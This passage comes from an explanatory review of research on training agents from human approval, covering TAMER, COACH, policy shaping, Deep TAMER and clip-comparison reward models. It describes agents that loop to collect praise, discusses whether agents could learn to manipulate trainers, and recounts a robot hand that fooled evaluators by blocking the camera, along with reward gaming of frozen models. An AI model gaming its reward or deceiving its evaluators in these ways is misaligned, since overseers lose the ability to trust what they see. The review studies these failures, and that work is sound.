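The simulation shows that random key presses could account for the lower score, but not that the trainers pressed keys at random. In a questionnaire, trainers with the uncertainty display who rated themselves as more empathetic tended to have worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004), perhaps because they were more eager to relieve the agent's apparent uncertainty. But this was one of 24 correlations the researchers tested, and only 38 people across all three groups completed the questionnaire.

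Li and colleagues compare these results to the management saying "you get what you measure". People shown a performance score tried to raise it, and people shown an uncertainty score tried to lower it. The uncertainty display may therefore have given trainers an objective that differed from the task's, much as predicted approval can do for an agent.

### Competition between trainers

The next studies showed trainers how their agents compared with other people's. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (2014), Li, Hung and colleagues recruited 85 people to train Tetris agents on Facebook. One group used the ordinary interface, and another saw only their own agent's performance. A third group also saw a leaderboard of their friends' and other users' scores, and a fourth got the leaderboard plus Facebook notifications about their ranking.

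People with a leaderboard trained longer and gave more feedback, and their agents played better. Those who hovered over its tabs more often tended to have better agents, with correlations of about 0.7 in both leaderboard groups. Competition may have motivated them, or people with successful agents may have enjoyed checking the scores.

Reports of the study differ on whether notifications helped. Both 2014 papers found that notifications increased training without further improving play. One of them, *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014), suggests that some trainers were teaching more complex behaviour, which would suit a different scoring rule. Many versions of Tetris, for instance, give bonus points for clearing several lines at once. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018) reports that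 notifications did improve learning, and that agents whose trainers had a leaderboard, with or without notifications, could score higher under a rule those trainers may have been pursuing.

*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger study with 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. Families and groups of friends sat in one room and spent up to 15 minutes training separate agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. Everyone saw a graph of their own agent's scores, and some groups also saw a leaderboard with every member's first name and score.

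The leaderboard significantly improved the agents' play (p = 0.035), and the best trainers benefited most. But *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) later analysed data from 498 of the visitors and found no significant increase in the amount of feedback. Too few participants is a less likely explanation here than in the Tetris studies. Competition may have led people to judge moves more carefully, or to concentrate on behaviour that scored points.

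The museum study also shows that a trainer's goals can differ from the official score. Finishing a level was worth 100 points, so visitors could do well by teaching Mario to run to the right. Li and colleagues noticed that after a while, many moved on to teaching other behaviours, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned nothing. Mario then had to unlearn some of the running, and average scores fell, though the agents may have been getting closer to what their trainers wanted.

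### Feedback from trainers' faces

People in the museum study gave much less feedback as their sessions went on, like trainers in earlier TAMER studies. The researchers hoped that facial expressions could eventually supply feedback without key presses. They told some visitors that happy and sad faces would help train the agent, although only key presses did.

These visitors moved their faces more, especially around the mouth. Competition also made people more expressive. The instruction did not noticeably change how often people pressed the keys, but agents trained by girls under 13 who had received it did worse (p = 0.008), possibly because it distracted some of the girls from the keys.

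The researchers then trained a neural network to predict whether each key press was a reward or a punishment from two seconds of video around it. They tested the network on people who were not in its training data. It was right 66% of the time for visitors with neither the instruction nor a leaderboard and 78% of the time for those with both, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Finally, the researchers replayed the recorded sessions and replaced each key press with the network's prediction. For the group with the most readable faces, agents scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when the program used the correct sign of every press. In the other groups, the predictions were only a little better than random feedback. No visitor watched an agent learn from their face, so the study didn't test how people would react to one that did, for example if Mario changed course because they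 laughed at something unrelated to the game, such as a relative's joke.

### Tactics that designers wrote and tactics an agent could learn

The designers chose all of these ways of influencing trainers. Knox and colleagues wrote the rule that made the agent choose bad moves when the trainer was silent, and their program never checked whether the rule worked. If a trainer had responded by giving up, the agent would have kept making bad moves. The displays and leaderboards had even less to do with the agents' learning, because the learning programs had no access to them.

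To learn manipulation, an agent would have to try different behaviours, receive more approval after some of them because the trainer had changed, and therefore repeat those behaviours. A standard TAMER agent could not plan such manipulation. Researchers later tested for it in language models trained on users' approval.

Suppose a trainer usually gives +1 for a good placement and −1 for a bad one, but a single bad placement would alarm the trainer into giving +2 for each of the next ten good ones. Making one bad placement would reduce the agent's total reward by 2 on that move and then increase it by 10 over the next ten. TAMER compares only the −1 and the +1 for the current move, so it makes the good placement.

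Setting the discount factor γ close to 1 would not be enough to change this, because the approval model Ĥ(s,a) predicts approval from the board and the placement, and *s* does not include whether the trainer is alarmed, bored or satisfied. When praise rises from +1 to +2, the model raises its prediction for good placements in general. It can't represent that praise is higher after a bad move unless that move leaves some trace on the board that the model can use. Knox and colleagues make the related point that an agent that learns only the value of actions in the task cannot model the human as part of its value function.

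TAMER also has no reason to end a trainer's silence, because silence does not lower the predicted approval of any move.

A TAMER agent still repeats moves that its trainer wrongly praises, but it can't plan to accept disapproval now to make the trainer more generous later.

Cobot came somewhat closer to what this would take, since it tracked how active each user was and gave earlier actions some of the credit for later feedback. In principle, it could have learned that certain actions made users more generous later, but with so few training examples it had little chance of doing so.

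Two robots that Li and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper did learn from their effects on people. One, a chess companion for children, measured how positive a child seemed before and after each empathic response, and used the change as its reward for choosing among responses. A preliminary study with 40 children found that its empathic behaviour had a positive effect. The other, a robot tutor, spent two months in preschool classrooms with 34 children. It calculated its reward from each child's facial expressions and engagement, and learned which ways of motivating each child worked best.

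Unlike TAMER, both robots had a reward that measured the person's state. But their designers had made influencing the child part of the task, and the children were not trying to train the robots to do something else. The robots therefore learned to influence the children, but this was not trainer manipulation.

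## Approval read as a comment on behaviour, 2013 to 2026

The circling cars and robots treated praise as something to collect. On the rival view, praise is a message about what to do. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue for this view with the example of a toddler trying to open a box. Her mother encourages her and then leaves, but the toddler keeps trying until the box opens. If she were trying to maximize encouragement, she should lose interest once it stops. Her persistence makes sense if she took the encouragement to mean that she was on the way to opening the box.

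Ho and colleagues base their argument on the difference between reward and value. Reward is how good an experience is in itself, while the value of an action includes what it leads to. Opening a jar of honey has value because eating the honey comes next. They argue that feedback works best as information about an action's value. Knox and colleagues had made a similar case for myopic TAMER agents.

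This argument is about how learners should treat feedback. Members of the same group also tested whether people give feedback that suits such a learner.

### The garden path

In their 2015 and 2019 papers, Ho and colleagues asked people to teach a virtual dog to walk into a house. The dog started in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid, with the house in the top-right corner. It had to avoid a garden covering the four tiles at the bottom right, so the correct route was up, up, right, right. After each step, the teacher picked a point on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats (+1).

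The researchers compared a reward-maximizing learner, which adds up discounted feedback, with an action-signaling learner, the Bayesian one described earlier.

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. The dog walks up, up and right, then turns down into the garden, goes down again, and steps left out of the garden to where it started. The two downward steps earn −1 each. The other four, including the step out of the garden, earn +1 each, so one lap totals +2. With γ = 0.9, endless laps are worth about 4.1 and walking straight home is worth about 3.4, so a reward maximizer never goes home. An action-signaling learner uses the same feedback to rule out the garden and walks into the house.

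In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single steps that together covered every possible move, each made by a different dog. Ho and colleagues reported in 2015 that for 36 of the 39, the feedback on the steps of the six-step lap added up to a positive total. In 2019 they calculated how a reward maximizer with γ = 0.99 would act on each person's feedback, and found that it would go round some loop in 38 of the 39 cases.

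People gave this feedback in two main styles. Fifteen broadly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-signaling model predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one back towards the start, so a dog could earn treats by walking back and forth. Neither model predicted this second style. Most of the people who used it had mentioned the house when asked beforehand what they were going to teach, so they had probably understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first.

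The result held when the scale did not mix words with physical rewards. Another 80 people used either a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, or a purely verbal one, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Their feedback contained a positive loop in 36 of 40 cases with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

Loops became less common when people taught one dog over several days. The dog was preprogrammed to improve and then, at the end, to follow the six-step lap. After two perfect days, 24 of 37 teachers still gave the lap a positive total. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the average total was 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero, because people had gradually praised correct steps less. This reduction in praise would be little help to a learner caught in a loop, because the learner would never have a perfect day for its teacher to respond to.

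### Teachers who watched the loops happen

The third set of experiments used live learning programs. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained one of six programs for ten "game days" of up to ten steps each. Four of the programs maximized reward and two used action-signaling.

People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but people who had an action-signaling learner were more likely to get it into the house. In the first experiment, people could not teach the whole task to any of the reward maximizers, which looped along the path collecting praise instead of going into the house. Programs that planned with a map of the grid did worse overall than programs that learned by trial and error, because they were better at maximizing reward and so better at exploiting the loops.

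The task could be taught. In simulations, all six programs eventually learned it from a teacher who moderately punished entering the garden or walking backwards and gave a large reward only for entering the house.

Real teachers did not move towards that strategy when their dogs failed. The researchers compared how much people praised the three correct steps before the last one, and found no sign that teachers of reward maximizers praised these steps less. In the first experiment, the planning programs received slightly more praise than the trial-and-error ones. The third experiment replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy named Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto a white carpet, and teachers again did not reduce their praise.

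A teacher can break a loop by praising the correct steps less or by punishing the return steps more. Ho and colleagues tested for the first change, while trainers in the Kermitbot study made the second, punishing more when their robots planned further ahead. The two findings therefore don't necessarily conflict. Neither group of teachers changed enough to stop most of the far-sighted learners from looping.

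Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. Their experiments are strong evidence that ordinary praise is a poor incentive for a learner that plans ahead, but weaker evidence that people expect the learner to reason about their intentions. Many of the teachers' responses would also have worked on a myopic approval maximizer, which was not among the six programs.

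### Feedback as a label that may be wrong

An agent that treats feedback as a message needs a rule for turning key presses into beliefs about the right action. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat each press as a label, "right" or "wrong", that is correct with probability C. For each action in each situation, the program counts Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. It then calculates the probability that the action is a good one:

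P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 and three give 0.985. More "right" labels bring it closer to 1. If the teacher is barely better than chance, with C = 0.55, three "right" labels give only 0.65.

The agent also learns from the task's coded reward. It chooses an action by multiplying the probabilities from the labels by those from its own experience. A reliable teacher therefore has a large influence early on, when the agent has little experience.

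Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. When the feedback was constant and correct, the method did much better than three others that turn labels into numerical rewards. Its advantage was less consistent when the feedback was worse. When the teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, one of the other methods did better in Pac-Man.

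Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, then collected labels for Pac-Man from 26 volunteers. The volunteers judged recorded games, so they never saw an agent respond to them. The researchers gave their labels to new agents and measured the average score over 1,000 games:

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
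| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do better, but its feedback was based on only one winning strategy. It sometimes labelled moves from other winning strategies as wrong, while people could approve of several ways to win.

### What silence means

Cederborg and colleagues found that their volunteers gave no label 30% of the time. A program that handles such silences wrongly can undo successful training.

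Counting silence as 0 is risky for the reason given in the discussion of Cobot, and an agent can abandon an action it has mastered after a few repetitions without feedback. Suppose an approval model predicts 1 for the mastered action and 0.6 for a worse one, and moves its prediction 20% of the way towards each new piece of feedback. If the trainer stops praising the mastered action, the prediction for it falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, which is below 0.6, so the agent switches to the worse action.

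Standard TAMER avoids this by skipping steps without feedback. But *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) points out that silence can carry information. Some dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and do nothing about mistakes, so a missing treat means the dog did something wrong. If a trainer only punishes mistakes, silence means the dog did something right.

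Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer's habits with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. They stay silent with probability μ₊ when they think an action is right and μ₋ when they think it is wrong. The probability of silence is therefore:

- after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer might misjudge 5% of actions and stay silent after 10% of the actions they think are right and 90% of those they think are wrong. Silence would then follow 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the program initially gives an action a 50% chance of being right, one silence lowers that to 14%. With a trainer who has the opposite habit, the same silence raises it to 86%. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent after actions they think are right and actions they think are wrong (μ₊ =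 μ₋), silence doesn't change the program's estimate.

Loftin and colleagues found that real trainers differ in these habits. In their first two online studies, volunteers taught a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from 12 different points. In 93 of 227 training sessions, trainers usually responded to both right and wrong actions. In 125 they usually responded only to right actions, in 6 only to wrong actions, and in 3 to neither.

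The mix of feedback strategies depends on who the trainers are. Some volunteers came from dog-training groups, and people with dog-training experience were more likely to use mainly rewards. Among paid online workers who trained the same dog, 151 of 178 sessions included responses to both kinds of action, and only 25 used mainly rewards. Any single fixed interpretation of silence would be wrong for many trainers in one group or the other.

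A second version, I-SABL, estimates during training what each trainer's silence means. It uses explicit feedback to learn which actions are right in some situations, then checks whether the trainer tended to be silent after right or wrong actions there. It uses that pattern to interpret silences elsewhere.

Both versions did well with live trainers. In the first study, SABL agents learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a TAMER-like program that ignored silence and 19% for a Cobot-like program that counted silence as 0. But SABL assumed in this study that μ₊ and μ₋ were equal, so it learned nothing from silence either. Its advantage must have come from other differences, such as using only the last key press after each action, which let trainers correct a mistaken press.

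The second study is better evidence that an agent can learn from a trainer's silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than SABL, with trainers who mostly used rewards. The agents' moves had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so the study could not show how either program would perform on tasks that require longer sequences of actions.

Cederborg and colleagues compared two fixed interpretations of silence and found that their Pac-Man agents learned better when it meant "good". This was true even with feedback from volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. The result may be due more to the recordings than to the volunteers, since the recordings showed fairly competent play and labelling every recorded move "good" also worked better than labelling every one "bad".

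A trainer who stops praising a mastered action could mislead I-SABL too. While the agent is learning, this trainer praises right actions and may ignore wrong ones, so their silence appears to mean "wrong". When the praise stops, the program would at first treat the silence as evidence against the mastered action. The model assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same throughout training, but in the first volunteer study, trainers changed strategy between the first and second half of about 15% of sessions.

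### The same action, praised and then punished

People may praise an agent less over time because they get bored, or because their feedback depends on how well the agent is currently behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

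The dog's moves were preprogrammed. It behaved as described in the first two rounds, and in the third it always took the detour. The researchers then compared how people judged the first step of that third round, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. Boredom can't explain this, because everyone had watched the same number of rounds. An approval model that stores one prediction for each action in each situation can't represent this pattern, because it would average the praise and the punishment or predict whichever came last.

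MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback measures the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always picks the worst action, V is about 0, so the middle action has an advantage (Q − V) of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to pick the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage falls to about −5. The best action's advantage is then about 0, so a trainer who gives feedback this way will stop praising it.

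Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback *f* to adjust the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the agent's policy, α is the step size, and π(s,a) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the change in θ that increases this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for common actions getting feedback more often. Praise makes an action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. Silence changes nothing, so an agent that has mastered an action keeps it when the praise stops.

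If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This still holds if the trainer adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a given situation. A uniformly generous trainer can lead an agent that plans ahead into loops, but does not change COACH's updates on average.

The user study supports policy dependence more clearly than it supports the exact advantage formula. When an alright dog takes its usual detour, the step's advantage is 0 because it is no better or worse than the dog's usual behaviour, but people gave the step an average score of −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog with its past behaviour in one condition and with the correct behaviour in the others. Participants were also told the preprogrammed dog's ability in advance, whereas a trainer normally has to work that out.

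### A robot that forgot what its trainer praised

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to train a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of the researchers was the trainer. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn the two that combined earlier lessons.

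The trainer used a technique from animal training to teach the robot to go to a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then led it to the cylinder with the ball and gave one large reward for the whole approach. COACH passed some of that reward back to earlier actions, and the robot learned to go to the cylinder by itself. TAMER credited feedback only to actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so it could not learn from a reward for the whole sequence.

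TAMER also lost behaviour it had learned earlier, and the researchers built a test to show how. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. To teach it to stay, the trainer used many rapid presses, which the program added together into a large reward. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer then rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward.

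Suppose the model predicts 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A single press counts as 1, so it lowers the prediction for staying towards 1. Once that prediction falls below 3, the robot drives forward because the praise for staying was too mild. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

The test shows that the failure is real, but the researchers chose the sequence of rewards to produce it, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary trainers would run into the failure. Their trainer also understood both algorithms and deliberately used strategies that suited COACH.

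### The case for maximizing approval anyway

The two views differ less if an approval maximizer seeks approval only for its next action. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, showed that a simple action-signaling learner prefers the same actions as a myopic approval maximizer, a program that adds up the feedback for each action in each situation and takes the action with the highest total.

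They also tested which learners people find easiest to teach. Their analysis covered 749 online workers, each of whom trained up to three virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog started next to the door and had to learn to go right from every tile. This is harder than it sounds, because the teacher first has to drive the dog away from the door and later reverse that lesson. Each dog had at most 40 steps to learn. Some people could preview how their feedback would change the dog's preferences, but this made no significant difference to the success rate, so the table gives the range across both groups:

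| Learner | Dogs that learned the whole task |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signaling, total feedback | 30–33% |
| Action-signaling, average feedback | 26–27% |

An ideal teacher who knew how each program worked could have taught all of them equally fast, in 11 steps on average. Chuang and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to people's expectations, and conclude that people expect a learner they can steer from moment to moment.

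A low discount factor was not enough. The most successful learner and the learner that averages its feedback are both Q-learners with γ = 0, yet people succeeded about half as often with the averaging learner. The two differ in step size. The averaging learner gives each new piece of feedback less weight than the last, while the most successful learner always moves 90% of the way towards the newest feedback. Such a large, constant step suits a task in which the teacher has to reverse early lessons.

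The program treated "do nothing" as 0, so if the teacher later stopped giving feedback, a single visit without feedback would lower a prediction of 1 to 0.1. This problem could not appear in the experiment because training ended as soon as the dog's policy was right.

The same study found that people adapted to the dog's progress. The researchers shuffled the feedback each person had given for each action on each tile, and gave it to simulated learners in the new order. None of the simulated learners learned the task. The order of the feedback therefore mattered, as we would expect if people respond to how the agent currently behaves.

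The 2023 paper on learned advantage by Knox and colleagues gives further support for approval maximizers. It builds on evidence that people who compare two clips judge how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, not just how much reward each contains. A model trained on such comparisons approximates the optimal advantage, which is about 0 for the best action and lower for the rest, the loop-free pattern described earlier. An agent should use these scores by choosing the highest-scoring action, as TAMER does.

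COACH compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so the correct feedback changes as the agent improves. The correct feedback would stay the same if people instead gave the optimal advantage, which compares the action with the best behaviour. Even counting silence as 0 would then be safe, because the mastered action would have a score of 0 all along and no worse action could score 0.6.

The evidence suggests that people judge actions sometimes against the best route and sometimes against the learner's current behaviour. Workers who punished a dog for taking the detour when it was already doing alright were judging it against the best route, but those who praised a bad dog for the same detour were not. In Ho and colleagues' study, teachers still gave correct steps about 0.43 on average after seven perfect days, which is more than either kind of advantage allows.

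The 2025 study of cute robots and the 2026 study of rated clips, both described earlier, suggest that no formula based only on the quality of an action will predict people's feedback exactly. An approval model without information about other influences, such as a robot's cuteness, will attribute their effects to the robot's actions.

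## Neural networks trained on live human judgements, 2017 to 2026

Most of the approval models described so far used features chosen by a programmer, such as the number of holes on a Tetris board. A deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, can instead learn from raw screen images. This let people use approval to train agents to play video games and control more complex simulated robots. The models could also be wrong in more ways, because a trainer can judge only a tiny fraction of the images an agent might produce, and the network must estimate approval for the rest.

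### Bowling from the screen

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) gave TAMER a deep network and had people train it on the Atari game Bowling. The network's input was the two most recent screen images, or 51,200 numbers. Nobody can give enough feedback in a few minutes to train such a network from scratch, so the researchers trained its first part in advance, without feedback, to compress screen images into 100 numbers from which a second network could redraw them. The trainers' feedback then only had to adjust a small network that used these 100 numbers to predict approval for each of four actions: up, down, bowl and do nothing.

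The program also stored each trainer's response with the actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, and every ten steps it learned again from a sample of these records. Trainers responded about once every 25 steps, so most updates came from stored feedback. Otherwise it worked like the original TAMER, always taking the action with the highest predicted approval.

Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 responses. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents finished better than their trainers.

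Two standard reinforcement learning programs trained on the game's score had learned nothing useful after 15 minutes. Even after days of training, such programs had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270. Another five people trained the original TAMER, which uses a weighted sum, on the same images, and it could not learn the game either.

An agent trained only on approval can therefore play better than its trainer, if the trainer recognizes good play. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, later based a research programme on the assumption that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Bowling suits that assumption well, because even someone who steers the ball badly can see within seconds how many pins it knocks down.

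### Comparing clips instead of pressing keys

Most deep reinforcement learning agents need far more practice than anyone could watch. In their 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by letting the agent practise in the background while a person judged short samples of its behaviour. Three processes ran at the same time:

- The agent practised, learning to maximize the total reward predicted by a neural network, r̂.
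- The program sent pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, to a person who chose the better one. The person could also call them equal or skip the pair.
- The program adjusted r̂ to fit all the choices so far.

The network r̂ is an approval model fitted to comparisons. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards it predicts for clips A and B, the program takes the probability that the person will prefer A to be:

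P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

With totals of 2 and 1, this gives 0.73. If the person chooses B, the program lowers R_A and raises R_B. The program also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.71 and limits how far one odd answer can distort the model.

Contractors answered 700 comparisons for most of the eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each answer took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

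The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' coded rewards. The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human judgements than a similar agent did with the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with real people came from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robots.

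The researchers also taught behaviours that had no coded reward. A one-legged robot learned repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, but it produced a less elegant flip.

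These agents added up predicted reward over time, which Deep TAMER did not. They could therefore work out for themselves how to reach an outcome that people liked, but they could also repeatedly collect reward from the reward model's mistakes.

### The hand in front of the camera

In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. OpenAI reports that the agent instead learned to move the hand into the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp on screen.

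*When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the evaluators saw the scene from one angle and could not tell a real grasp from a hand in front of the object. They preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so the reward model learned to predict high reward for those images, and reinforcement learning made the behaviour more common. The agent could learn this without knowing what the evaluators saw, because it only had to put its hand in that position by chance and receive more predicted reward for it.

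This agent learned to manipulate its trainers, whereas designers had programmed the Tetris agents' bad moves. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. OpenAI presents the case as an illustration and doesn't report how many evaluators there were or how often the trick appeared.

### What agents did when the judgements stopped

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting people's judgements only at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

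DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes how an agent can come to exploit errors in its reward model. The agent keeps reaching new situations after the feedback stops, and the model has to estimate their reward without human judgements. Some of its estimates are too high, which gives the agent a reason to seek out those situations. If the model badly overrates one behaviour in a thousand, an agent acting at random will rarely try it, but an agent that maximizes predicted reward will repeat it once it finds it.

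The rallies resemble Kermitbot's loops, but these agents had no signal that the game had ended. They would therefore choose a loop only if the model rated it higher than scoring points.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) studied the problem more systematically. In nine Atari games, agents first imitated an expert's recorded play and then learned from comparisons, as in the 2017 study. For each game, the researchers froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

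None of the new agents did significantly better than agents that had learned alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. As training went on, their predicted reward rose sharply while their actual scores collapsed.

The experiments that tested early-only judgements used no human feedback. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that compared clips by the game's own reward. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen models apparently came from simulated judges too, because the researchers picked the best of several runs for each game and had only one run per setting with human judges. Camera angles and kindness couldn't distort the simulated judgements, so these cases are clear evidence of errors in the models themselves, but they don't show how often such errors occur with human judgements.

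### When the model learned people's habits

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to compare clips and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Agents trained by people did about as well as those trained by the formula in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Breakout and Pong, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The model learned this preference, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which the game's score does not. The agent became passive, since staying still made it less likely to die.

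The annotators also seemed to prefer clips of the agent exploring in a particular direction. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where agents got stuck repeating behaviour that led nowhere. The researchers had expected the preference to help in games that require a lot of exploration. Kermitbot's trainers could cause the same problem by praising each step towards the water.

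Random mistakes explain only part of the difference between people and the formula. The annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added errors at similar rates to the simulated judgements, performance barely changed in most games but fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Three faults

These failures look alike from outside because in each one the agent gets a high predicted reward but does the task badly. Their causes differ, and the cause determines whether more feedback will help.

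| Fault | Did the model predict the person's judgements correctly? | Did the person see what had happened? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person was fooled | Yes | No | The hand in front of the object |
| The person's habit was copied | Yes | Yes | Easy hits in Breakout and Pong, passive play, reward pits |
| The model was wrong about the person | No | Nobody had judged the behaviour | Endless rallies, frozen models in three Atari games |

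If a fake grasp fools the person, more judgements from the same camera view only strengthen the model's prediction that the grasp is good. The person needs better information, which the white lines supplied.

When a model copies a person's feedback habits, more feedback helps only if the person notices the result and changes how they give it. Some of Kermitbot's trainers noticed and punished more, but often not enough. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators judged new clips about every six hours throughout training, and the agents still fell into reward pits. A person comparing two clips, each less than two seconds long, may never see that the agent has been repeating itself for an hour.

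More feedback helps most when the model mispredicts the person's judgements. Once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips, the person rates it poorly, and the model's predicted reward for it falls. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the model. With continuing feedback, scores sometimes dropped for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained many errors. Leike and colleagues recommend continuing feedback for the same reason, and suggest that agents help decide when they need it, since a person can't watch all the time.

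The faults can overlap. The agent that dropped the ball was using the annotator's real preference for hits, but the annotator might have objected to a clip that showed the whole trick. A model can accurately copy a habit from the situations people judged, then apply it to situations they would have judged differently.

Leike and colleagues call exploits of a faulty reward model "reward gaming". They distinguish this from "reward tampering", in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, such as the program's code or the feedback itself. They considered the examples of tampering known in 2018 somewhat contrived.

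Hiding the end of a game protected Kermitbot from loops, but it can also cause failures that have little to do with approval. In the submarine game Seaquest, it removed much of the penalty for dying, and Ibarz and colleagues' agents never learned to come up for air. The formula attached only a small penalty to the end of a game, and the extra time to shoot enemies while underwater outweighed it. Agents trained on comparisons scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the game's score.

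### How far simulated judges can stand in for people

Most of the evidence that continuing feedback corrects a model came from simulated judges, so it matters how closely they resemble people. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) compared people with a simulator in a simple navigation task, where each path was labelled by the kind of behaviour it showed. People's labels differed from the simulator's 30% of the time. People often accepted paths that ended just outside the target region, which the simulator rejected. The agents still learned similar sets of skills from either source.

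*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also found only a small gap, with agents that learned from its eight participants' ratings doing slightly worse than agents that learned from simulated ratings. Both studies suggest that simulated judges can give a reasonable idea of how well a method learns. They are less informative about faults that come from people's habits, because simulated judges follow a formula based on the task's reward and don't have those habits.

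### Fifty trainers and a mouse

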